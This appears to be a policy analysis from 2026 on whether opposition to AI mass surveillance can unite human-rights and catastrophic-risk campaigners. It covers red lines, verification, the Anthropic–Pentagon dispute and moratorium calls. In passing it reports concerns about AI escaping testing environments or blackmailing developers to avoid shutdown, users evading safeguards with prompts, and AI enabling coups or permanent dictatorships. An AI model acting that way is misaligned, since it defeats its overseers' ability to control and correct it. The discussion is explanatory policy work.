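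Even the narrow definition would meet resistance from democracies. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that intelligence agencies may intercept communications in bulk if there are sufficient safeguards. Human rights law usually permits an intrusion if it is necessary and proportionate, which can depend on the threat, whereas a red line applies in all circumstances. After a bombing, a government bound by the narrow definition could not use AI to search the phone records of everyone who had been nearby. Some supporters of a red line would accept that restriction, but many people who dislike mass surveillance would not, which makes it harder to call the practice universally unacceptable. By contrast, no comparable emergency would justify a government helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

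### What an inspector would check

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Suppose such a body sent inspectors to find out whether a city's police were complying with the narrow definition. They would need to examine:

1. contracts for cameras, matching software and data storage
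2. the servers that receive the video, and the software running on them
3. the watchlists and databases, including how many people are on them and why
4. the logs of searches, alerts and deletions
5. the permits for those searches, to compare with the logs

Outsiders can sometimes do the first check without the government's help, as Beraja and colleagues did using Chinese police contracts. A government that expected inspections could stop publishing its contracts, but doing so would be a warning sign.

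The remaining checks require access to police and intelligence systems. Surveillance is easier to hide than uranium enrichment, which takes a large plant and leaves physical traces. Before inspectors arrive, a police force can send its video to a different server, then show them only ordinary cameras and edited logs. Genuine logs would reveal whom the state is watching. This is some of the most sensitive personal data in the country, and few intelligence agencies would let foreigners see it.

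Limits on the behaviour of AI systems could avoid some of these problems. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists surveillance of public spaces under both kinds of red line. The behaviour limit would require an AI agent to refuse to track the neighbours' movements or monitor a street, even if its user orders it to. Testers could check this in a laboratory, without access to police files, by giving the agent such orders in many forms.

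The article concedes that the developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will obey a red line. The models' inner workings are opaque, and even if developers could analyse them, they would probably find that the models break the line, because the models learn by imitating people and people do unsafe things. Users also search for prompts that get around the safeguards. A behaviour limit also works only for a system that can identify the task it is being given. Facial recognition software compares two sets of numbers, and the comparison is the same whether the face belongs to a murderer or a protester. At most, a behaviour limit could keep general-purpose AI out of surveillance. That would be worth having, because it would make analysing the collected data slower and more expensive. A company can already try to impose such a limit by contract, as Anthropic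 did in a dispute with the US military, but a government can look for another supplier or run a model that it controls.

### A comparison with nuclear launch

In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The campaign cites the agreement as proof that rivals can agree on a red line. The statement is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections, but it is more promising than the UNESCO sentence on surveillance.

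The nuclear line is easier to define because it concerns one decision. It has a grey area, since AI might analyse radar data or recommend a response, and a president with minutes to decide might simply follow the recommendation. But the central case is clear. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, while nearly every government has police cameras or phone records.

Outsiders could not verify compliance with either the mass surveillance red line or the nuclear command one, so the main difference between the two lies elsewhere. No nuclear power would let foreign inspectors examine the software in its command system. The campaign itself calls for red lines to be "clear and verifiable", and neither line meets the second requirement.

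The more important difference is that a leader who uses AI to watch the population gains power, while one who let a machine launch missiles would give power away and risk an accidental war. Leaders therefore have good reason to comply with the nuclear red line even when nobody is checking, so it can do some good without strong verification. A surveillance red line needs strong verification, which is very hard to provide.

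### Türk's speech of September 2026

Volker Türk, the High Commissioner, addressed both human rights and catastrophic risk when he opened the Human Rights Council's session on 7 September 2026. In *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), the recording of his speech, he said he shared the concern of people in the AI industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He said an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, is too powerful. He wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chain to agree, at a minimum, on red lines. He also asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

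Türk did not list the red lines. His examples were about loss of control, and he then turned to AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. He mentioned surveillance once, much later, in a passage on protest and free expression, where he said digital surveillance was becoming "an increasingly powerful tool of repression" in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. He did not connect this with AI or with the red lines.

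Advocates who cite the speech as support for a red line on mass surveillance are therefore claiming more than he said. His red lines may also be poorly suited to limiting mass surveillance, because an agreement among the countries that host advanced AI could restrict what their companies build and export, but police in Angola could keep using the cameras they already have.

One speech covering dozens of crises is weak evidence that Türk has lost interest in surveillance. Two months earlier, at a UN technology summit in Geneva, he had said that AI was fuelling mass surveillance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Komiseri Türk, yapay zekanın insanlara hizmet etmesini sağlamayı görev edindiklerini söyledi*. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a session on red lines that his office helped to run in Geneva that summer, where participants discussed prohibitions or moratoriums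 for AI uses that are incompatible with human rights. Still, Türk did not follow Bachelet in naming remote biometric recognition as something to suspend, even though the world's attention was on AI.

In October, the same session of the Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI's effects on human rights. The resolution called for a ban on uses contrary to human rights, according to *BM’den yapay zekâ uyarısı* (Kaya, 2026). States have accepted this principle before, and it does not settle the main dispute, because governments that scan crowds say they are respecting human rights.

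### The Global Dialogue in July

The organisers of the Global Call had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define the red lines. Delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. GDN Online noted that the meeting was never meant to produce a treaty.

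Rights groups tried to get surveillance onto the agenda. In May the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) urged the Dialogue to recommend prohibiting certain uses of AI. Just before the meeting, Global Partners Digital (2026) wrote that international bodies and civil society already broadly agreed that a red line against biometric mass surveillance was needed.

In his opening speech, published by the UN as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made red lines one of four priorities. He said AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in justice, health care and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide", but he did not mention surveillance. His rule for policing would be easy to satisfy, since a trained officer in Britain already reviews every live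 facial recognition alert. The rule addresses the risk of wrongful arrests far better than that of crowd scanning.

After the meeting, five civil society coalitions asked the two co-chairs to use the official summary to name specific cases where there was "clear or emerging consensus" for a prohibition or moratorium (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Read Out Report*, 2026). They listed biometric mass surveillance alongside social scoring, AI that enables lethal force, and AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is one of the few proposals to include both surveillance and catastrophic risks in a single set of red lines.

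The consensus the coalitions describe is mostly among rights groups and UN experts. The coalitions cited Human Rights Council resolutions as evidence of consensus, but the Council has never adopted the moratorium on remote biometric recognition that Bachelet recommended.

The co-chairs did not adopt the list as common ground. The abstract of their summary, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of emerging convergence, none of them red lines or surveillance: AI's promise for development, unequal access to it, human rights throughout its life cycle, and international cooperation. Under human rights, the abstract singles out the protection of children, one of the six areas raised at the campaign's workshops.

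### Guterres's November proposals and the deadline

During the General Assembly's main week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 23 November Guterres and the government of Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where he asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these things. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he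 wanted states to develop it within a year.

Surveillance is not on the list, and a framework based on testing advanced models would not cover most of it. Police could use an approved facial recognition product with a watchlist of journalists, and the product would still pass its safety tests.

In Bridgetown, Guterres warned about power moving from states to a small number of companies and individuals, whereas the UN officials who called for surveillance moratoriums were worried about power moving from citizens to states. Both can happen at once, particularly when a company sells its software to a state, but a government that hears only Guterres's warning may conclude that it needs more control over AI.

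The next day he told the Security Council about three risks to peace: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he again insisted on human control of nuclear weapons and asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. He did not list surveillance, but this omission means less than the one in July because the Council's subject was conflict.

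Governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline of 31 December 2026. Five weeks before that date, which is also his last day in office, Guterres was still asking them to start talks on a framework he hoped to see in late 2027. A General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement that only opened negotiations was still possible in December, but the Dialogue had not produced the agreed red lines that such a text was supposed to welcome. The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027.

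## The case for joint advocacy by rights and catastrophic-risk groups

Human rights groups mostly lobby separately from catastrophic-risk groups, which worry mainly that AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The argument for joint advocacy is that both already ask for much the same thing. They want governments to stop a technology until someone shows it is safe, and they fear creating a power that nobody could later take back.

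### A shared form and burden of proof

In 2021 Bachelet asked states to suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI until adequate safeguards were in place. Four years later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. The signatories want a prohibition on developing it, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter put the number of signatories at more than 50,000. FLI calls this a prohibition, but its exit conditions make it a moratorium.

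WeMove Europe's petition *Por una IA al servicio de la ciudadanía* (2026) combines both subjects, asking the EU for stronger data protection laws and a moratorium on developing dangerous AI systems. The moratorium would last until companies demonstrated to independent bodies that their systems were safe.

Normally a company can release a product, and a police force can switch on a camera, unless someone else proves that it is unlawful. A moratorium makes the company or the police prove first that it is lawful. The reason is similar in both cases: outsiders rarely have the information they would need to prove otherwise. NEC would not disclose the details needed to test its facial recognition system for bias, and even the developers of the largest AI models cannot fully explain how the models work.

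However, the two camps would need different kinds of proof. Testers can count a face-matching system's mistakes by trying it on volunteers in a street, but nobody can safely run an equivalent trial on a superintelligence, because they would first have to build something close to one. Rights groups also ask for more than safety, since even a camera that never made a mistake would fail the human rights test if police had no real need for it. FLI's letter has no test of necessity, unless its requirement of public support counts as one. A joint campaign could therefore agree on who must supply the proof long before it settled what proof to require.

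### How surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent

Catastrophic-risk writers have their own reason to oppose mass surveillance. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose its future potential much as it would by going extinct. The economist Bryan Caplan had earlier examined how a dictatorship might become permanent, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Combined with later work on AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

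1. A government learns to watch everyone. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers for 16 million people, and still could not listen to most conversations. AI can sort messages, footage and travel records without a comparable staff.
2. The government finds its opponents before they can organise. Protest movements start small, and police who can map the contacts of the first dozen members can arrest them all.
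3. Machines replace the people who might refuse an order. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on a crowd of about 70,000, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people seizing power have always needed the cooperation of many others, and that AI could remove this need.
4. The regime outlives its leader. Caplan thought totalitarian states had tended to soften when the founders' successors believed less strongly than they did. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals without any drift and keep enforcing it.
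5. No outside country remains strong enough to intervene, or free enough to show people an alternative.

Some governments can already do part of the first step, and Beraja and colleagues' study of Chinese police purchases is evidence for the second. But facial recognition only weakened unrest in that study, which is far less than making revolt impossible. The third and fourth steps depend on much more capable AI, and the fifth on world politics. Caplan, writing before modern AI, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. A sceptic could add that a moratorium on cameras would not stop a determined dictator, because one family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s with far less technology.

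The argument is useful even without proof that a bad government would become permanent, because each step makes one harder to remove. A moratorium on remote biometric recognition would address the first two steps, and limits on autonomous weapons would address the third. OHCHR made the same point more modestly when it advised states to plan for political change. A rights group can act on that advice without taking a position on the far future, and a catastrophic-risk group can treat biometric surveillance as an early part of a larger danger.

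### Anthropic's two contract limits

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described AI surveillance and autonomous weapons as tools that an autocracy could use to entrench itself. A month later, he defended limits on both in a public dispute with the US Department of Defense.

The Pentagon had a $200 million contract with Anthropic. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the company would let the military use its model, Claude, in war, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. This would have allowed more surveillance than it might seem, because American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that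 AI can automatically combine such records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, so the limit on them worked like a moratorium that better models might end. The limit on domestic mass surveillance was closer to a ban.

When Amodei refused to drop the limits, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reported. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon.

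Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their companies to refuse the same two demands. This was the closest the catastrophic-risk side came to offering support, since many people at these companies worry about such risks, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. On the rights side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that has fought government surveillance for decades, joined a coalition that filed several court briefs supporting Anthropic. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for EFF, Guariglia (2026) argued that companies should not face penalties for refusing to carry out mass surveillance of people in the United States.

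Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. She concluded that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". Fortune expected the government to fight the ruling. A narrower case about a different rule was still before an appeals court in Washington.

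The ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the government. But as Guariglia noted, Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. The ruling also does not prevent the Pentagon from buying from a supplier with fewer limits.

The Anthropic dispute is the best evidence that surveillance can unite rights and catastrophic-risk groups, because surveillance was one of the two issues in dispute. But EFF's coalition based its case on freedom of speech, and a group could support Anthropic on that ground without having any opinion about frontier AI.

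The two camps would also disagree about the limits. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected people in the United States, and Amodei accepted lawful foreign intelligence work. A human rights group could hardly accept that as enough, because people elsewhere also have a right to privacy. On weapons, according to Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals want to halt the use of AI anywhere in the military "kill chain", the process from finding a target to striking it. Anthropic objected only to removing humans from that process.

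One of the government's arguments could help a joint campaign. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but if one of the world's richest buyers cannot check what it is buying, that is also a good reason to make every seller prove its product is safe before selling it.

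### The statement of 29 September 2026

By September, the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic had argued in published research that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 12 September, Amodei called on companies to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported the call, according to an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

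Anti-surveillance campaigners responded quickly. Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group that has run many campaigns against AI surveillance. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she agreed with the executives that their technology was dangerous, calling unregulated AI "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". Türk had raised both dangers, to rights and to humanity, in his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September.

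On 29 September, civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre counts more than 60 organisations and experts combined. They include several members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups. One of these members, Nigeria's Media Rights Agenda, published the full text of the call in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

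The signatories want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and start negotiating a binding international agreement. They ask companies to stop developing, deploying and selling the models, and investors to pause funding. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors check advanced and autonomous models before release, against internationally agreed standards for safety and human rights. Regulators have access to the systems, and certification includes effective ways to contain a model and shut it down.
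2. Companies disclose what they spend on AI development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and corrective action.
3. Companies identify, prevent and address harm to human rights and the environment across the AI value chain. They and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
4. Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control. These include recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, if it could outrun people's ability to contain it.
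5. Governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors, such as health and finance.

| | Bachelet, 2021 | FLI's letter, 2025 | Civil society statement, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Sale and use of AI with a high risk for human rights | Development of superintelligence | Development, deployment, financing and sale of frontier AI |
| What would end the halt | Adequate safeguards | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Binding safeguards, independent oversight and effective enforcement, set out in five conditions |
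| Separate halt on remote biometric recognition in public | Yes | No | Not among the demands on governments, companies and investors |

The first three conditions closely resemble steps that OHCHR set out for facial recognition in 2020. The fourth comes from the catastrophic-risk side. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Fortune that it would be "insane" to pursue recursive self-improvement and hand control to a system that was not clearly aligned, or reliable in pursuing the goals people intended. Rights groups now ask governments to prohibit much the same thing.

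The demand to stop development also goes beyond Bachelet's proposal, which would let a company keep building a high-risk system as long as nobody sold or used it. Her approach is reasonable for a face-matching camera, which does little harm in a laboratory. But catastrophic-risk groups fear that a sufficiently capable model could escape or cause damage before its developer sells it, and the September signatories' demand addresses that fear.

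The moratorium in the September statement would probably last longer than Bachelet's, because it requires standards that governments agree on internationally, and those negotiations have barely begun. A country could meet Bachelet's conditions for biometric recognition largely through its own laws and regulators.

The statement's signatories mention surveillance briefly, writing that AI is already "accelerating surveillance and weapons systems" in a list of harms that also includes fraud, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. A halt on frontier AI would help somewhat, since an intelligence agency could not get a new general-purpose model for searching phone records. But a police camera van could keep scanning, because its software isn't a frontier model.

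In the text that Media Rights Agenda published, the signatories list fields ranging from civil liberties and workers' rights to schooling and the environment, but they do not mention AI safety. The statement is therefore strong evidence that rights groups have adopted a demand from catastrophic-risk groups, but much weaker evidence that the two are campaigning together. Either could have written the title of an opinion piece that Business and Human Rights Centre published the next day, *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

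### Surveillance in other joint declarations

One way to judge how much surveillance matters to a coalition is to ask whether its demands would change if the text didn't mention it. Anthropic would have had one limit instead of two, while the September signatories would have lost an example but kept their three main demands.

The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, assembled an unusually mixed set of signatories for *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who warn of catastrophic risk; Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, scholars better known for studying the harm AI does now; and Mary Robinson, a former High Commissioner for Human Rights.

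The sixteen signatories name peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment as three urgent areas. Mass surveillance is the first harm they mention under human rights, so it is more prominent than in the September statement. They ask governments to regulate companies and call for a more inclusive global dialogue, but they don't propose suspending or banning mass surveillance or anything else. Neither request depends on the reference to surveillance.

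The declaration contains a compromise between rights groups and catastrophic-risk groups. Its signatories, including Bengio and Russell, agree that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". They use the word "catastrophic" only for biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and do not mention AI escaping human control. In a separate statement, The Elders had called the rapid progress of AI without proper global regulation an existential threat to humanity.

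*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has wider organisational support. Its website displays 42 organisations, including FLI, ControlAI, Pause AI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several religious groups, and the democracy groups Common Cause and Protect Democracy. Its principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, individual liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Surveillance is relevant to at least two of these but has no heading of its own.

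Amnesty, Access Now and EFF are not among the organisations displayed. The closest is probably the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose founder, Marc Rotenberg, previously ran the American privacy group EPIC. The declaration has united catastrophic-risk groups with unions, churches and parents more than with campaigners against facial recognition.

Campaigners give surveillance more prominence when they ask the public for signatures. Ekō's petition supporting the declaration, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), warns that AI is "being used to spy on our every waking moment". The website of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by online video creators, includes "surveillance dystopias" in a long list of worries, alongside scams and deepfakes. But the campaign's signatories endorse only a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety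 plans to deliver their signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

These campaigners presumably expect concerns about surveillance to persuade people who have never thought about superintelligence. If they are right, catastrophic-risk groups have a practical reason to work with rights groups, who know far more about surveillance. But the partnership would be one-sided if those concerns were used only to attract signatures for a demand that did nothing to restrict surveillance.

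A joint campaign would at least start with people who have already worked with both camps. At least seven of the sixteen signatories of the Elders' declaration, including Robinson, Bengio, Russell and Crawford, also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The Global Call's supporting organisations include Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, as well as PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety. Media Rights Agenda endorsed it in 2025 (*MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'*) and joined the call for a moratorium on frontier AI a year later. Of these coalitions' texts, only the Global Call lists a ban on mass surveillance as a possible rule.

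Many rights groups still campaign separately. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, British organisations and experts asked the prime minister for an AI law based on human rights. The law would ban technologies fundamentally incompatible with those rights and set up an independent regulator. The signatories, who include the director of Big Brother Watch, did not ask for a halt to frontier AI. Their law could restrict live facial recognition, but none of their five demands addresses catastrophic-risk groups' concern about AI escaping human control.

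## The case against relying on surveillance as common ground

One of the best-known papers on catastrophic risk discusses universal surveillance as a way to prevent a catastrophe. This is awkward for an alliance built on opposition to mass surveillance, and it is one of four objections to basing a joint campaign on that issue.

### Preventing catastrophe by watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2019. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

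1. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. This was luck. If physics had let people build a bomb at home from ordinary materials, nobody could have uninvented it.
2. A later discovery might be that easy to misuse. A virus that one person could engineer is a plausible candidate.
3. Among billions of people, a few would use such a weapon, even if it killed them too.
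4. Police mostly act after a crime, which would be too late.
5. Civilisation would therefore survive only if governments could stop almost anyone before they acted.

To show what this might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI analyses the recordings as they come in and alerts an officer when someone seems to be doing something dangerous.

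Bostrom thought that a possible black ball was a considerable reason in favour of global surveillance, and a stronger one the more probable the danger, but he did not recommend building such a system. He left open whether the world is vulnerable in this way. He also warned that a tyrant could misuse the system, and suggested requiring several independent parties to agree before it could operate.

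This reasoning is harder to defend under human rights law. Proportionality alone might not rule out the tags, because almost any intrusion looks small beside the end of civilisation. But OHCHR also sets the condition that no measure may impair the essence of a right, and a compulsory microphone around the neck plainly would. A rights group can therefore oppose the panopticon however high the risk. A catastrophic-risk group that compares probabilities might oppose it only as long as it thinks a permanent dictatorship, the danger Toby Ord described, is more likely than a homemade plague.

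### From data centres to people

Most proposals for enforcing limits on advanced AI involve watching computers. Yonadav Shavit set out an early design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Data centre chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps records that explain how its training produced that snapshot.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the records.
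4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can secretly collect enough chips for a large training run.

Shavit's system excludes consumer devices and is meant to keep developers' models and data confidential. But verification might extend beyond hardware. Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Three use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and the other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also prohibit some AI research. Chip monitoring can't detect a conversation between researchers about a prohibited idea, so a government enforcing that rule would have to find out what researchers were doing.

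Rules about using AI would affect many more people. To find out whether anyone is asking a model for help with a pathogen, someone has to check the requests. AI companies already run software that looks for dangerous ones. If a treaty made this screening compulsory and gave governments the results, the screening would amount to scanning private messages, which a moratorium using the broader definition of mass surveillance discussed earlier would prohibit.

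As AI training becomes more efficient, hardware monitoring could also reach further into ordinary life. Suppose a dangerous model takes 16,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. After five years it would take 500 chips, and after ten years about 16, which would fit in an office. Inspectors would then have to check a very large number of buildings.

The best reply is that monitoring chips now could remove the need to monitor people later. Frontier models still need huge data centres, and only a few companies can make the chips. Counting chips reveals nothing about anyone's movements or conversations. If limits prevented companies from building a dangerous model, governments would have less reason to look for people misusing it. Bostrom himself favoured slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

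This reply works well for a treaty on large data centres, but less well as the number of chips needed falls. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power. Rights groups could insist on a guardrail that lets inspectors examine hardware and training records but never users' requests. If a catastrophic-risk group refused, the rights groups would learn early that the two camps did not really agree about surveillance.

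### Different laws for different machines

A law aimed at the most capable AI models would miss most police cameras, while a law aimed at cameras would miss the models.

| Measure | Police van matching faces | Agency using AI to search a whole country's phone records | Company training a more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on remote biometric recognition in public | Stops | Continues | Continues |
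| Red line on AI searches of records about the general population | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Halt on frontier AI | Continues | Loses access to new models | Stops |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | Continues | Continues | Continues, unless AI is doing too much of the work |

The last measure comes from the *Statement on RSI 2026*, published on 24 September 2026 by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. Two of these groups run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The statement lists systematic human rights violations among the crises that governments must prevent, but a limit on self-improving AI would not shut down any surveillance cameras.

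The call five days later for a moratorium on frontier AI is a little less clear-cut. In the text that Media Rights Agenda published, the signatories define frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous AI models" that could cause severe or widespread harm to people. Most people use the term for the most capable general-purpose models, and a government would almost certainly read it that way, though a campaigner could argue that the signatories' definition covers the software behind a city-wide face-matching network.

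The *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* asks companies to stop making and selling the prohibited tools, and to delete any models built with illegitimately acquired biometric data. Much like the demands of catastrophic-risk groups, this would restrict development, but a company could still train a superintelligence as long as it didn't use it to recognise people in public.

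A coalition can answer this by making two demands at once. The camps already want to put pressure on many of the same people, since both the ban letter and the September statement address investors, companies and governments. They also agree on outside scrutiny. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four recent open letters on AI. One came from a rights project, one from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, and two from people concerned with independent evaluation. All four treat independent oversight as essential, which suggests that the right to inspect AI systems might unite more people than opposition to surveillance.

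However, inspectors of a frontier model might test whether it helps with weapons, while inspectors of a police camera would need its watchlist and deletion records. Governments could also accept one demand and drop the other, much as mass surveillance dropped out of the Global Call's six areas of risk. Partners could agree in advance not to endorse a deal that dropped either demand, but a group focused on catastrophic risk might find that promise hard to keep if governments offered it a strong treaty on frontier AI.

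### Distant risks and present harms

Many rights campaigners have suspected that talk of extinction serves the companies building AI. In May 2023, more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Amnesty International's *Global companies must act now to ensure responsible artificial intelligence* (2023) called this "a brutal double irony", because the signatories had created the technology and had the power to make it safer. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* argued that the debate had shifted from real-world harm to a story the industry told about itself. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* complained of "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" while AI-powered surveillance was already violating rights.

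The dispute intensified around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which concentrated on frontier models and invited only a few civil society representatives. Seven organisations and five individuals signed a statement published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They pointed to harm from existing systems, including the use of biometrics in migration, security and schools, and asked governments to enforce existing laws first. They also warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts could give it more power and produce rules that did not fit the problem.

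The signatories argued that laws on testing and liability would be "critical groundwork" for dealing with future risks. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Another, the AI Now Institute, had signed the 2021 letter calling for a ban on biometric surveillance. So even during the two camps' best-known quarrel, a few organisations from each signed the same document.

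By September 2026, Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a group that campaigns against surveillance, had accepted the AI executives' warnings but wrote that otherwise "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say". She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to avoid rules that entrench the largest companies or undermine open source models, which anyone can download and run.

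The last condition could cause trouble in an alliance. Some catastrophic-risk groups want to restrict the release of very capable open models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Greer makes a fair point that this restriction might leave a few companies in control of the technology. But once a dangerous model is available to download, a government could stop people from using it only by inspecting private computers, which campaigners against surveillance should find even more objectionable.

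In October, 84 organisations and individuals, mostly from outside the West, signed an open letter from MAP-AI, a project run by a research centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative. The summary in MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance* (2026) welcomes the concerns raised by AI company leaders and employees, but insists that they should reinforce, not displace, attention to harms that others have documented for years, including "enhanced surveillance". The signatories also prefer several overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. They therefore disagree with many catastrophic-risk groups, and probably with the rights groups that had asked for a binding international agreement three days earlier.

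The best reply to the fear of displacement is that worrying about one AI risk may not reduce worry about others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

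That is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about diplomats, who have limited time and limited space in a communiqué. António Guterres's November proposals omitted surveillance, which fits the campaigners' fear. This does not prove that concern about extinction pushed surveillance out, since many governments had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Rights groups have also used the new interest in AI red lines to raise their concerns, for example at the Geneva session that two of their coalitions ran with OHCHR, as the Global Network Initiative reported.

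### Governments that want to keep their cameras

A treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The 2021 ban letter names both among the countries where surveillance of protesters and civilians has harmed people's rights. A strong clause against mass surveillance would give both another reason not to join.

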